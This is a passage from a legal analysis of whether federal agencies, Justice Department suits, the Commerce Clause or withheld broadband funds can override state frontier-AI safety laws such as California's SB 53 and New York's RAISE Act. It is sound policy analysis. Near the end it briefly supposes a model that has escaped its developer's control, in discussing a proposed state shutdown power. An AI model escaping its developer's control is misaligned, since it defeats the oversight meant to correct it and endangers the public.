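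But the Transportation Department acted under a car safety statute. Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC (1986) covers an agency that lacked authority from Congress. The FCC had told states how to calculate depreciation on telephone equipment when setting rates for local calls. Congress had reserved local service to the states, so the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could not impose its method there. The Court wrote that an agency can preempt state law only when it is "acting within the scope of its congressionally delegated authority".

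Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) made it harder for agencies to exceed the authority Congress gave them. For forty years, under the Chevron doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges may still consider the agency's view, but they must now decide for themselves what the statute means. The FCC therefore cannot defend a preemption rule merely by showing that its reading of the Communications Act is plausible.

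### The FCC and a federal reporting standard

The FCC was looking for a way to preempt state AI laws before the December order. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan told the commission to check whether state AI rules interfered with its work, according to *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge. In September 2025 the chairman, Brendan Carr, said the Communications Act might let the commission block "heavy handed" state rules, though Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reports that experts doubted it. That autumn the commission asked the public for legal theories that would support preemption, according to HWG's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025), a request that an agency with clear authority would seldom need to make. After the order, Carr said the commission would open the proceeding and was "open-minded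 on where that goes", FedScoop reported. The proceeding is still waiting for the Commerce Department's list.

Carr's main candidate for overriding state AI laws is section 253 of the Communications Act, which forbids state rules that prohibit, or have the effect of prohibiting, any entity from providing a "telecommunications service". The act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. A chatbot does not do this, because it produces new text in response to a prompt.

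Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia, including Republican-led Utah and Tennessee, made this argument to the FCC on 17 December 2025 in the California Attorney General's *Reply Comments of the States* (2025). They argue that AI is an "information service", the act's term for offering a way to generate, store, process or retrieve information over a telecommunications network, and that the FCC has no general power to regulate such services. Public Knowledge argues that an AI model may not fit even that definition if it reaches its users over broadband, because a federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that broadband is itself an information service.

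Even if a court accepted that section 253 covers AI models, the commission would have to show that SB 53 prohibits somebody from providing a service, or comes close to doing so. The states cite a 2008 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which required an actual or effective prohibition, not just a possible one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have continued to release models since SB 53 took effect. Section 253 also protects state requirements that are necessary for public safety and welfare, provided they treat competitors equally. SB 53 has a good claim to that protection, although the states object that relying on it would unfairly make them justify their own laws.

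The federal disclosure standard mentioned in the order would go further than blocking state laws, because it would require AI companies to file reports. Section 253 only allows the FCC to stop states from enforcing barriers to telecommunications. It does not let the commission demand information about safety tests from a company like OpenAI.

The FCC has some implied authority, known as ancillary authority, to regulate matters closely connected to its express duties. Public Knowledge explains why this would probably not help the agency override state AI laws. In 2005 a federal appeals court struck down an FCC rule requiring television sets to recognise copy protection, because the commission's power covered the broadcast and not what a device did with the programme afterwards. SB 53 is even further from the commission's work, because it applies to how a company trains, tests and secures its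 models, and most of that happens before any customer's message travels over a network.

The FCC might have a case against a state law that, unlike SB 53, banned telecommunications companies from using AI to route calls, detect fraud and manage networks. Companies told the commission that they use AI for these purposes, and a ban could plausibly prevent someone from providing phone service.

### What happened with net neutrality

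California has already defended a technology law against an FCC attempt to keep states from regulating. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites, or charging for faster delivery. The FCC adopted such rules in 2015, when it classified broadband as a telecommunications service. In an order that took effect in 2018, the FCC repealed them, reclassified broadband as an information service, and barred states from adopting stricter rules.

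In Mozilla v. FCC (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the FCC's repeal of its net neutrality rules but struck down the agency's blanket ban on state rules. The FCC had argued that it no longer had the power to impose net neutrality on broadband. The court reasoned that, if so, the FCC "equally lacks the power to preempt state law" on the same subject. The FCC's preference for an unregulated market did not give it that power. The court left the FCC free to argue later that a particular state law conflicted with its order.

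California had enacted its own net neutrality law in September 2018, and the Justice Department and industry groups sued, the department within hours. The state agreed not to enforce the law while the Mozilla case was pending. In February 2021 the Justice Department, by then under President Joe Biden, dropped its suit, and a federal judge denied the industry groups' request to block the law. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in ACA Connects v. Bonta (2022), holding that the FCC could not preempt California's law after giving up its authority over broadband. The court also rejected the argument that the state law conflicted with federal policy, because the commission lacked the regulatory power to back that policy.

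A federal appeals court in New York later reached a similar conclusion about that state's law requiring low-cost broadband for poor households. A court also applied the rule against a Democratic administration in 2016, when it overturned the FCC's attempt under President Barack Obama to override Tennessee and North Carolina laws that restricted city-owned broadband networks, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*.

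These cases strongly favour SB 53. The FCC had regulated broadband networks for years as communications networks, but it has never regulated AI models, so it has even less authority to rely on. ACA Connects was an appeal about a preliminary injunction, and the Supreme Court has not adopted its reasoning, but the decision binds the federal trial courts in California that would probably hear a challenge to SB 53.

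California won the net neutrality case, but its law went unenforced for more than two years because the state agreed to wait. SB 53 is already in force, and California has little reason to agree to a similar delay.

### The FTC and state laws that require deception

Unlike the FCC, the Federal Trade Commission clearly has authority over AI companies, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in almost every industry. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft of the policy statement that the order had demanded by March. The FTC (2026) said that a law like Colorado's was "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described the statement as proposed.

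The commission argues that AI companies have led people to believe their models try to give the most accurate answer, so a company that secretly trains a model to pursue some other goal, such as correcting for historical injustice, is deceiving its customers. If a state law requires a company to do this, the company cannot obey both the state law and Section 5, and federal law overrides the state law. This last step is sound. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the draft as saying that a law requiring a firm to deceive its consumers "obviously conflicts" with the federal ban.

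A state law that requires deception is much harder to find. Under the draft, a company can avoid liability by telling customers truthfully and prominently what its model aims to do. Unless a state forbids that disclosure, the company can comply with both state and federal law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) suggests the commission could respond that a law like Colorado's is an obstacle to federal policy because it pushes companies to alter answers in ways that are hard to explain fully. The paper also notes that state transparency and risk management requirements could arguably coexist with truthful disclosure.

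Because SB 53 does not regulate a model's answers, the commission's best argument would be indirect. To meet the act's framework duty, a developer may train its model to refuse questions about making nerve agents, and a refusal departs from what the user asked for. But SB 53 lets the developer choose its own safeguards and requires it to describe them publicly, so the objective is not secret. The draft warns that a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough. If a framework on the company's website were not prominent enough, SB 53 would not prevent the company from adding a notice inside the product.

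The privacy group EPIC disagrees with the FTC and thinks companies that ignore state AI laws are more likely to be deceiving people than companies that follow them. This is persuasive for SB 53, because a developer that publishes a safety framework and then quietly abandons it has misled anyone who relied on it, and could face claims from both the FTC and the state.

A focus on disclosure may not protect a state law from the FTC. The agency's draft statement treats Colorado's replacement law, which is built around disclosure, as possibly preempted, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). But the FTC objects that developers may remain liable when their customers' use of AI leads to discrimination, and SB 53 creates no such liability.

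Even a final FTC policy statement would not by itself preempt state law. It would set out for companies how the commission reads Section 5, and a judge could disagree. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's announcement, in the introduction to a labelling rule, that federal drug approval preempted certain state lawsuits. To preempt state law, the FTC would have to issue a binding rule through a slow statutory procedure or persuade a court in an actual case.

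Some groups that usually want less regulation are also uneasy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the commission that state laws raise free-speech problems but urges it to be restrained about its power under Section 5. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, supports several parts of the draft but says others depart significantly from the commission's established approach.

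The statement could still lead a company to comply less fully with a state law if the company feared that compliance would prompt an FTC investigation. That risk is real for discrimination laws but small for SB 53, because the draft's theory barely applies to it.

### A lawsuit by the United States

The remaining option is for the Justice Department to sue a state, as the order directs. States have no immunity from suits by the federal government, but the department must still show that the state law injures the United States itself and identify the federal law or constitutional rule that the state has broken.

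Both are easy to show when a state interferes with a federal statute. In Arizona v. United States (2012), the Supreme Court struck down three parts of an Arizona immigration law because they conflicted with detailed federal immigration statutes. The government has a harder time when it claims that a state has violated somebody else's rights. In 1980 a federal appeals court dismissed a Justice Department suit over police abuse in Philadelphia because no statute allowed the attorney general to sue on behalf of the people whose constitutional rights were at stake. By the same reasoning, the department could not sue California just because SB 53 might violate OpenAI's freedom of speech. Courts elsewhere need not follow that decision, and the Supreme Court left the wider question open in 2021 when it dismissed a federal suit over Texas's abortion law without deciding whether the government could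 bring it.

This helps explain why the department has worked through xAI's cases. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join private equal protection suits on grounds such as race or sex, and the Colorado case was about equal protection. In Minnesota the department filed only a statement of interest, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a filing gives the government's opinion without making it a party, so it does not need an injury of its own.

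If the department sued alone, it would most naturally claim an injury to interstate commerce. In 1895, the Supreme Court allowed the government to sue to stop a strike that was obstructing the railways and the mail. Whether SB 53 burdens commerce enough to be unconstitutional is a separate question.

The order also suggests that "existing Federal regulations" preempt state AI laws, but hardly any address frontier safety. No federal regulation requires a developer to publish a safety framework or report a critical safety incident, and none forbids it. The closest thing was a reporting scheme that President Biden began in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government collect information from industry. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that California later adopted.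 Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finished the regulation meant to make the reports routine. The scheme would not have conflicted with SB 53 anyway, since a company can report to two governments.

The administration could argue that the absence of federal rules is itself a policy, and that state rules obstruct it. The net neutrality cases weigh against this argument, as does Kansas v. Garcia (2020), in which the Supreme Court let Kansas prosecute immigrants who had used other people's Social Security numbers to get jobs. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the "priorities or preferences of federal officers". A president's preference for minimal regulation seems to clearly fit that phrase.

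The federal government could have a stronger claim against a state law that regulated the government's own work. States may not regulate federal operations directly or single out federal contractors for worse treatment. In 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for workers at a federal nuclear site than for other workers to claim compensation for illness. SB 53 treats every frontier developer alike, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

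### Where SB 53 gives way by its own terms

The California Legislature also wrote clauses into SB 53 that make a direct conflict with federal law less likely. Under one clause, the act yields to any federal law that preempts it, but this adds little to the Supremacy Clause, which already makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law.

The clause on federal contracts is more generous. Where one of SB 53's duties "strictly conflicts" with a contract that a frontier developer has signed with a federal body, the developer is excused from that duty as far as the conflict goes. A contract is not normally a law that preempts state statutes, so California has conceded more here than the Constitution clearly requires. For example, if the Defense Department hired a developer to build a model and the contract prohibited the company from revealing anything about the model's capabilities, the developer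 could leave that information out of its SB 53 reports.

The administration could try to make wider use of this clause. It would need only a developer willing to sign a contract, not an act of Congress or a court victory. The word "strictly" should limit the clause's effect. A contract term that forbade a company from publishing its reports would probably create a strict conflict, but a term that excused it from state AI laws would not, because the company could still publish them. There is no sign that any agency has used contracts in this way, and a term covering a company's ordinary commercial models would be hard to justify as part of a government purchase.

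SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to issue regulations designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident reporting rules. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require reports to California. A developer that tells the office it will follow the federal standard satisfies the state's incident reporting duty by complying with that standard, and violates SB 53 if it fails to comply.

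Because guidance documents qualify, the standard would not have to come from Congress. If the White House's Super Intelligence Force wrote a serious standard for incident reports, California could choose to accept it, but the office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions. A weak FCC standard would not qualify, so it could displace California's reports only if the commission had the power to preempt them. The clause does not affect the framework, the transparency report or the summaries of internal-use risk.

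## Do the state laws place an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce?

The state laws probably do not place an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce under the law as federal courts now apply it, although the Supreme Court was deeply divided when it last considered the subject. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Since the nineteenth century, the Court has inferred from that power that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

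A Commerce Clause claim has a large advantage over the FCC and FTC theories because it does not need a federal statute. But the Justice Department left it out of its Colorado complaint, and the fullest versions of the argument come from a venture capital firm and a few scholars.

### The three tests

Judges apply three tests, which the Ninth Circuit's *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025) explains clearly. The main one forbids protectionism. In *City of Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept other states' rubbish out of New Jersey's landfills. A law that favours local businesses over outsiders, in its wording, purpose or effect, almost always fails. It survives only if the state shows that it is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose.

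Another line of cases concerns extraterritoriality, a state's regulation of business beyond its borders. In Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig (1935), the Court struck down a New York law that barred dealers from selling milk they had bought in Vermont for less than New York's minimum price. In Healy v. Beer Institute (1989), it struck down a Connecticut law that made brewers promise that their prices there were no higher than in neighbouring states. The Court wrote in Healy that a state may not regulate commerce wholly outside its borders, even if that commerce has effects inside them. It also told judges to consider what would happen if many states passed similar laws.

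Pike balancing applies to neutral laws that burden interstate trade. In Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The grower was packing them just over the border in California and would have had to build a $200,000 plant in Arizona. The Court ruled for the grower and held that a neutral law with a legitimate purpose stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The Yale Journal on Regulation quotes another part of the test, under which the burden courts will tolerate depends on the nature of the local interest and whether a less burdensome rule would serve it as well.

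Challengers have won under Pike mostly when a state obstructed transport. In 1981 the Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double trailers, which most nearby states allowed. Truckers had to drive around Iowa or move their loads to smaller trucks, and the state could not show that the longer trucks were more dangerous.

### What the Supreme Court decided in the pork case

Any challenge now has to deal with National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). California's Proposition 12 bans the in-state sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions. Californians eat a lot of pork but the state produces very little, so nearly all the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The industry estimated that the law would raise production costs by 9.2 per cent, or $290 million to $348 million in total. The trial court dismissed the producers' lawsuit before hearing evidence, and the Supreme Court upheld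 the dismissal by five votes to four.

The producers mainly argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce in other states. NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) explains that all nine justices rejected this argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the milk and beer cases were about deliberate discrimination against outsiders. He added that in a national market many state laws, perhaps most, influence behaviour elsewhere, so the producers' rule would threaten many ordinary statutes.

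The Court left open one kind of extraterritoriality claim, that a state might violate the Constitution by directly regulating out-of-state transactions between people with no connection to it. Its example was the Illinois takeover law in Edgar v. MITE (1982), which let state officials block an offer for a company's shares even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois.

The justices could not agree on a reason for their ruling on Pike balancing. They disagreed about whether judges can weigh a financial burden against a benefit such as the humane treatment of animals, and about whether the producers had alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

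| Justices | Can judges weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Return the case to the lower court |

Six justices thus accepted balancing and five found a substantial burden, but the producers lost because only four justices agreed with them on both points.

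A challenger to SB 53 or the RAISE Act would therefore need a fifth vote. Justice Amy Coney Barrett might provide it if the law's benefits were easier to measure than a moral objection to pig crates. Preventing property damage may qualify, though she could well find lives and dollars just as hard to compare. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan were willing to weigh burdens against benefits but would need a heavier burden than the pork producers had alleged. This count assumes that the justices keep to their 2023 views. The four dissenters also did not say that Proposition 12 failed the test. They wanted the lower court to decide whether the producers had a valid claim, and Andreessen Horowitz's legal essay on the subject incorrectly describes them as voting to invalidate the law.

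### How lower courts have read the decision

When no majority of the Supreme Court agrees on a reason for a decision, lower courts normally follow the narrowest ground that supports the result. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the view of the four justices who found no substantial burden was controlling. Legal Planet's *Has the Supreme Court Declared Open Season on Interstate Commerce?* (2023) called that odd because five justices had disagreed with those four.

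The Ninth Circuit answered the question in a second lawsuit over the pork law, *Iowa Pork Producers Association v. Rob Bonta* (2024). It held that only the Supreme Court's result was binding and returned to its own 2021 decision in the first pork case, under which a challenger must plausibly allege a significant burden on interstate commerce. That happens "only in rare cases", and higher compliance costs alone are not enough. Judge Consuelo Callahan agreed that the 2021 decision was binding, but concluded from the justices' votes that the claim would otherwise have survived. The 2024 ruling is unpublished, so of the two Ninth Circuit decisions only the 2021 one sets precedent.

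In Flynt v. Bonta, a published precedent from March 2025, the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to California's cardroom licensing rules. The state denies a licence to anyone who owns more than 1 per cent of a casino-style gambling business, even a legal one in Nevada. The owners who sued argued that California was controlling their investments elsewhere. The court disagreed on all three tests, because the state was only attaching a condition to a licence to do business in California. It also noted that judges usually accept the benefits a state claims unless they are "illusory", and that some courts have given public safety rules a strong presumption of validity.

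In *Peridot Tree WA, Inc. v. WA State LCB* (2026), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the dormant Commerce Clause to state cannabis licences. Regulatory Oversight's *Circuit Split Emerges on State Marijuana Residency Rules* (2026) reports that the court refused because federal law makes marijuana illegal, whereas the First and Second Circuits had struck down similar residency rules. AI developers sell a legal product, so this decision does not protect SB 53.

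Other federal appeals courts are not bound by the Ninth Circuit, and two have been more receptive to extraterritoriality claims. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that limited what drug manufacturers could charge wholesalers, even in sales outside the state, if the drug later reached a Minnesota patient. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, ruled in 2017 that Indiana could not tell out-of-state makers of vaping liquid how to design and run their factories. That decision predates the pork case, but a company challenging Illinois's SB 315 would cite it.

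### The patchwork argument

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, has made the most detailed case against the state laws in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). The paper argues that the pork producers who challenged California's standard lost partly because they had choices. They could raise only some pigs to that standard and others more cheaply, pass on the cost, or stop selling in California. An AI developer, however, normally trains one model and offers it everywhere. It cannot publish a safety framework that covers only the risks to New Yorkers, so New York's rule in effect becomes a national rule.

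Leaving the state may not be an option either. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot stop someone in New York from running it. Companies that offer free chatbots have no price to raise. Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that the paperwork the RAISE Act requires may not make anyone safer, and that a malicious company could complete it and still release a harmful product.

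The argument that state laws burden interstate commerce becomes more serious with each additional state. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states by March 2026. Developers could need separate legal advice for each of fifty states, and some states' rules might contradict others. Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines (1959) is a good precedent for the concern about contradictory rules. Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck crossing both states could not obey both laws without changing its equipment on the way. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule even though it was a safety measure.

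Chief Justice John Roberts's partial dissent in the pork case also supports this argument. Meat from one pig goes to many states, so the producers said that even farmers who did not want to sell in California would have to comply. According to the American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Ends Looming Legal Threat*, Roberts saw this as harm to the interstate market itself, not just to particular firms. An AI model is even harder to divide among state markets than a pig. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* likewise argues that AI is more closely tied to interstate commerce than pork is.

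Some advocates rely on other parts of the Constitution. Kavanaugh suggested several, including the Import-Export Clause and the Full Faith and Credit Clause, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant Commerce Clause*. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, builds on several such provisions in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025), which names the RAISE Act as an example of state AI legislation. In the Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine*, he argues that courts should treat laws that obstruct commerce differently from laws that merely burden it. He draws on Buck v. Kuykendall (1925), in which Washington State had refused to let a bus operator run between Portland and Seattle. A trial judge would have little reason to adopt this distinction before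 a higher court did. Requiring a developer to publish a document also looks much less like an obstruction than refusing to let a bus cross the border.

### Replies to the patchwork argument

*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, is the most direct reply and calls the commerce argument "legally dubious". In the Pike case, Arizona's only interest was the reputation of its melon growers, and the Supreme Court expressly said that it was not dealing with a safety law. Bullock thinks federal judges are unlikely to override the New York legislature's policy judgment about whether its safety rules are worth their cost. He accepts that a state could still break the constitutional rule, for instance by exempting local developers from duties it imposes on outsiders.

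The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* disputes the idea that online services cannot be divided by state. A federal judge blocked a New York internet law on that basis in 1997, because website owners could not tell where their visitors were. Companies can now tell, and the essay points out that the Supreme Court considered how the internet had changed when it upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornographic sites in 2025.

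That reply works well for chatbots but less well for safety frameworks, because blocking visitors from Ohio would not make a framework easier to write. But a developer has little need to separate the states here. SB 53 requires the company to publish how it manages the model's risks, which people in Ohio can also read, but it does not change the model they use. Proposition 12, by contrast, changed how farmers in Iowa raised pigs, and the Supreme Court still let it stand.

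The a16z lawyers Ramaswamy and Perault also accept that state AI laws rarely treat out-of-state companies worse than local ones, which removes challengers' easiest way to win. They add that judges almost never have the data to compare costs and benefits properly. They see this as a reason to collect better evidence, but in court a lack of evidence usually hurts the challenger, who has to show that the burden is clearly excessive.

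### SB 53

SB 53 is unlikely to fail the discrimination test. It applies to developers based on their computing power and revenue, regardless of where they are headquartered. Several of the largest, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are based in California, so much of the burden falls on the state's own industry. Perault and Ramaswamy suggest that some AI laws could protect large local companies from outside competitors, but SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large companies. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, a commentary in the conservative Daily Signal, also observes that state AI laws apply equally to in-state and out-of-state firms.

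The extraterritoriality test is harder because SB 53 has no explicit link to California. Its definition of a frontier developer does not require the company to have an office, customer or server in the state. Matt Perault of a16z raises this in the firm's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a discussion with three appellate lawyers. One of them, Paul Mezzina, distinguishes California's ban on selling pork from badly treated pigs, which the Supreme Court allowed, from a hypothetical ban on Iowa farmers treating pigs badly if the meat later reaches California. He thinks the hypothetical ban would still raise serious questions.

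SB 53 looks somewhat more like the Iowa example, because it regulates the developer rather than a sale. Its duty to summarise the risks of internal use extends furthest beyond California. A company in Texas could train a frontier model, use it only in its own Texas offices, and still have to give California a summary of any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from that use.

There are two reasons to doubt that this would invalidate the act. First, California's courts presume that a state statute does not apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to, so they could read the act as covering only developers with real ties to California. Allon Kedem, another of the lawyers in the a16z discussion, says that courts often narrow general wording to avoid constitutional problems. Second, the argument that the pork case left open applies only to people with no connection to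 the state, and a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue almost certainly has customers in California. The most plausible loss for California is therefore a ruling that exempts one unusual developer or activity and leaves the act in force for everyone else. A federal judge dismissed a similar claim against California's climate disclosure laws in 2025.

William Jay, the third lawyer, objects to laws that stop a developer from releasing a model anywhere until it has filed paperwork with one state, which he sees as that state demanding a say over the national market. SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to publish its transparency report by the time it releases the model, but does not require it to file anything or get the state's permission first.

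Under Pike, a challenger in California would probably fail at the first step. The Ninth Circuit requires a significant burden, and the cost of writing and publishing documents is the kind it says is not enough.

### The RAISE Act

Most of the published criticism of the RAISE Act concerns an earlier version. When Perault and Ramaswamy wrote in September 2025, the bill based its threshold on training costs and would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They warned that a plaintiff could use that ban to keep a developer in Washington State from publishing a model at all. The final act follows SB 53, which has a high revenue threshold and no such ban, so their concern for start-ups now has much less force.

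The 2025 version of New York's act was limited to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". If that clause still governs the amended act, New York has a better answer to an extraterritoriality claim than California has. But the clause could cover a company that published its weights elsewhere and had no dealings with New York, if somebody else ran the model there. Mezzina says that courts will care whether a developer directed its conduct towards the state or was connected to it only through the actions of others. Given the final revenue threshold, almost any large developer would probably have some New York business. The most plausible exception is a foreign company that releases open weights.

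New York's law is also more exposed than California's because most leading developers have their headquarters outside New York, so most of the compliance cost falls on out-of-state companies. This is not discrimination under Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland (1978), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil refiners running petrol stations even though every affected refiner was from out of state. But Barrett found a substantial burden in the pork case partly because the costs would fall mainly outside California. That reasoning fits the RAISE Act better than it fits SB 53, and the Ninth Circuit's strict threshold does not bind judges in New York.

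Rules from New York's new office could also create a constitutional problem. Jay's objection would apply fully if the office required developers to get approval before releasing a model, but it would hardly apply to a rule about the format of incident reports.

### Can a developer comply with all three laws?

As the laws stand, a developer can comply with all three states' laws: California's, New York's and Illinois's. It can write one framework that covers every subject the three states require, publish it once, and send it to any state that requires a copy. It can meet the shortest reporting deadline and send the same facts to every state at once. California and New York do not prohibit the independent audits that Illinois will require.

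The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found several overlapping features in SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Michigan bill while all three were pending. SB 53 allows but does not require companies to redact sensitive material, so a company could also meet a stricter disclosure rule elsewhere. None of the known duties conflicts in the way that state rules requiring curved and straight truck mudguards did in Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines (1959).

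A developer does have to track three sets of rules and deal with three enforcers, and a mistake in one report could lead to trouble in several states. This compliance burden would grow if twenty more states passed similar laws. However, if all fifty states copied SB 53, a developer would still need only one framework, though it would have to make many more filings. The 1,500 bills that Ramaswamy and Perault count cover all kinds of AI legislation, from chatbots to hiring, not just frontier safety.

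### A Pike calculation with numbers

Neither a16z essay estimates the cost of complying with SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and there is no accepted way to estimate how much a published framework reduces the chance of a catastrophe. A calculation can still show which numbers matter. The cost figures here are assumptions, set high to favour the challenger.

Suppose that ten developers each spend $10 million a year on the work SB 53 requires, enough for about 20 specialists at $300,000 each and $4 million in outside help. The total is $100 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $10 million is 2 per cent of revenue. The pork producers estimated that their production costs would rise by 9.2 per cent, with a total cost about three times that of the developers. Four of the justices who ruled against them did not consider that a substantial burden.

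The California Legislature found that major developers were already publishing frameworks, so much of this spending would happen without the law. If SB 53 accounts for a fifth of the spending, its cost is $20 million.

For the benefit, take the smallest event that meets the act's property threshold, $1 billion in damage, and assume that all of it happens in California. Then take a much worse event that kills 10,000 people across the country. Federal transport regulators value a prevented death at roughly $13 million, which makes the loss $130 billion. Pike counts local benefits, and California has about 12 per cent of the population, so its share is $15.6 billion. To break even, SB 53 would have to reduce the yearly chance of each event by the following amounts:

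| Event | If the law costs $100 million a year | If the law costs $20 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in damage, all in California | 10 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| 10,000 deaths nationwide, California's share | 0.64 percentage points | 0.13 percentage points |

A challenger would point to the first row. It is hard to believe that a disclosure law cuts the annual chance of a billion-dollar disaster in California by ten percentage points, or even two. California would point to the last figure, a reduction of about 1 in 780. Such a reduction is plausible if disclosure leads even one company to fix a serious weakness, but nobody can demonstrate it.

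The result depends almost entirely on a probability that neither side knows. Justice Antonin Scalia was complaining about this sort of difficulty when he compared Pike balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy", a line repeated in Denning's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). A law that costs somewhat more than it is worth can still survive, because the burden has to be clearly excessive. Ramaswamy and Perault admit that no one knows whether $3 of cost for each $1 of benefit would be enough for a law to fail. A judge in the Ninth Circuit would probably dismiss the case before considering any of these numbers.

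New York has about 6 per cent of the US population, so its share of the benefit from preventing a national disaster is half of California's. A developer that already publishes a framework under California's SB 53 also gives New Yorkers most of the benefit before New York's RAISE Act adds anything, but for the same reason the RAISE Act costs that developer very little. It would be unfair for a challenger to count the full cost of a framework against New York while crediting the benefit to California. If a court struck down SB 53, the RAISE Act would account for more of both the benefit and the cost.

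The balance could change if California adopts the emergency shutdown power that state agencies have recommended. An order to shut down a model could cut off customers in every state, much as Iowa's truck rule disrupted traffic far beyond Iowa. California could reduce this burden by limiting the order to users in California, but that would do little to contain a model that had escaped its developer's control. A court would then have to weigh a heavy burden on interstate commerce against a serious safety benefit, and the votes in the pork case don't make clear who would win.

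## Can federal money be withheld from states that keep these laws?

No state is known to have lost federal money over its AI laws. The administration would probably lose in court if it tried to withhold any under the statutes now in force. The threat could still work, because a state that wants the money may give in before a judge rules. If California promised not to enforce SB 53, the administration would not have to prove the law unconstitutional, which is the main difficulty of a lawsuit over interstate commerce.

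### Where the $21 billion came from

Congress created the BEAD programme in 2021 and gave it $42.45 billion, the largest single federal investment in broadband infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). A formula in the statute divides the money among 56 states and territories. Each state holds a competition among internet providers and pays the winners to connect homes and businesses that have poor service or none. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) must approve each state's plan.

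Congress also let states spend BEAD money on things other than building networks, and this money is known as non-deployment funds. Under the Biden administration's rules, the permitted uses included workforce training, telehealth, digital literacy and cybersecurity. In June 2025 NTIA withdrew its approval of all plans for these uses. It also dropped the programme's preference for fibre-optic cable, which allowed more use of cheaper technologies such as satellite. By September 2026 the states expected to spend about $18.2 billion on construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026), and NTIA expected about $21 billion to remain. Administrative costs account for some of the difference between the sum of these figures and the programme's total.

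NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, has described the $21 billion as savings. Four Democratic members of Congress objected in a June letter published by the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026). They argued that the money belongs to the states and that, under the statute, whatever a state fails to use by its deadline goes to other states, not back to the Treasury. NTIA's December 2024 announcement that it had obligated all $42.45 billion to the states supports their argument.

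### The missing guidance

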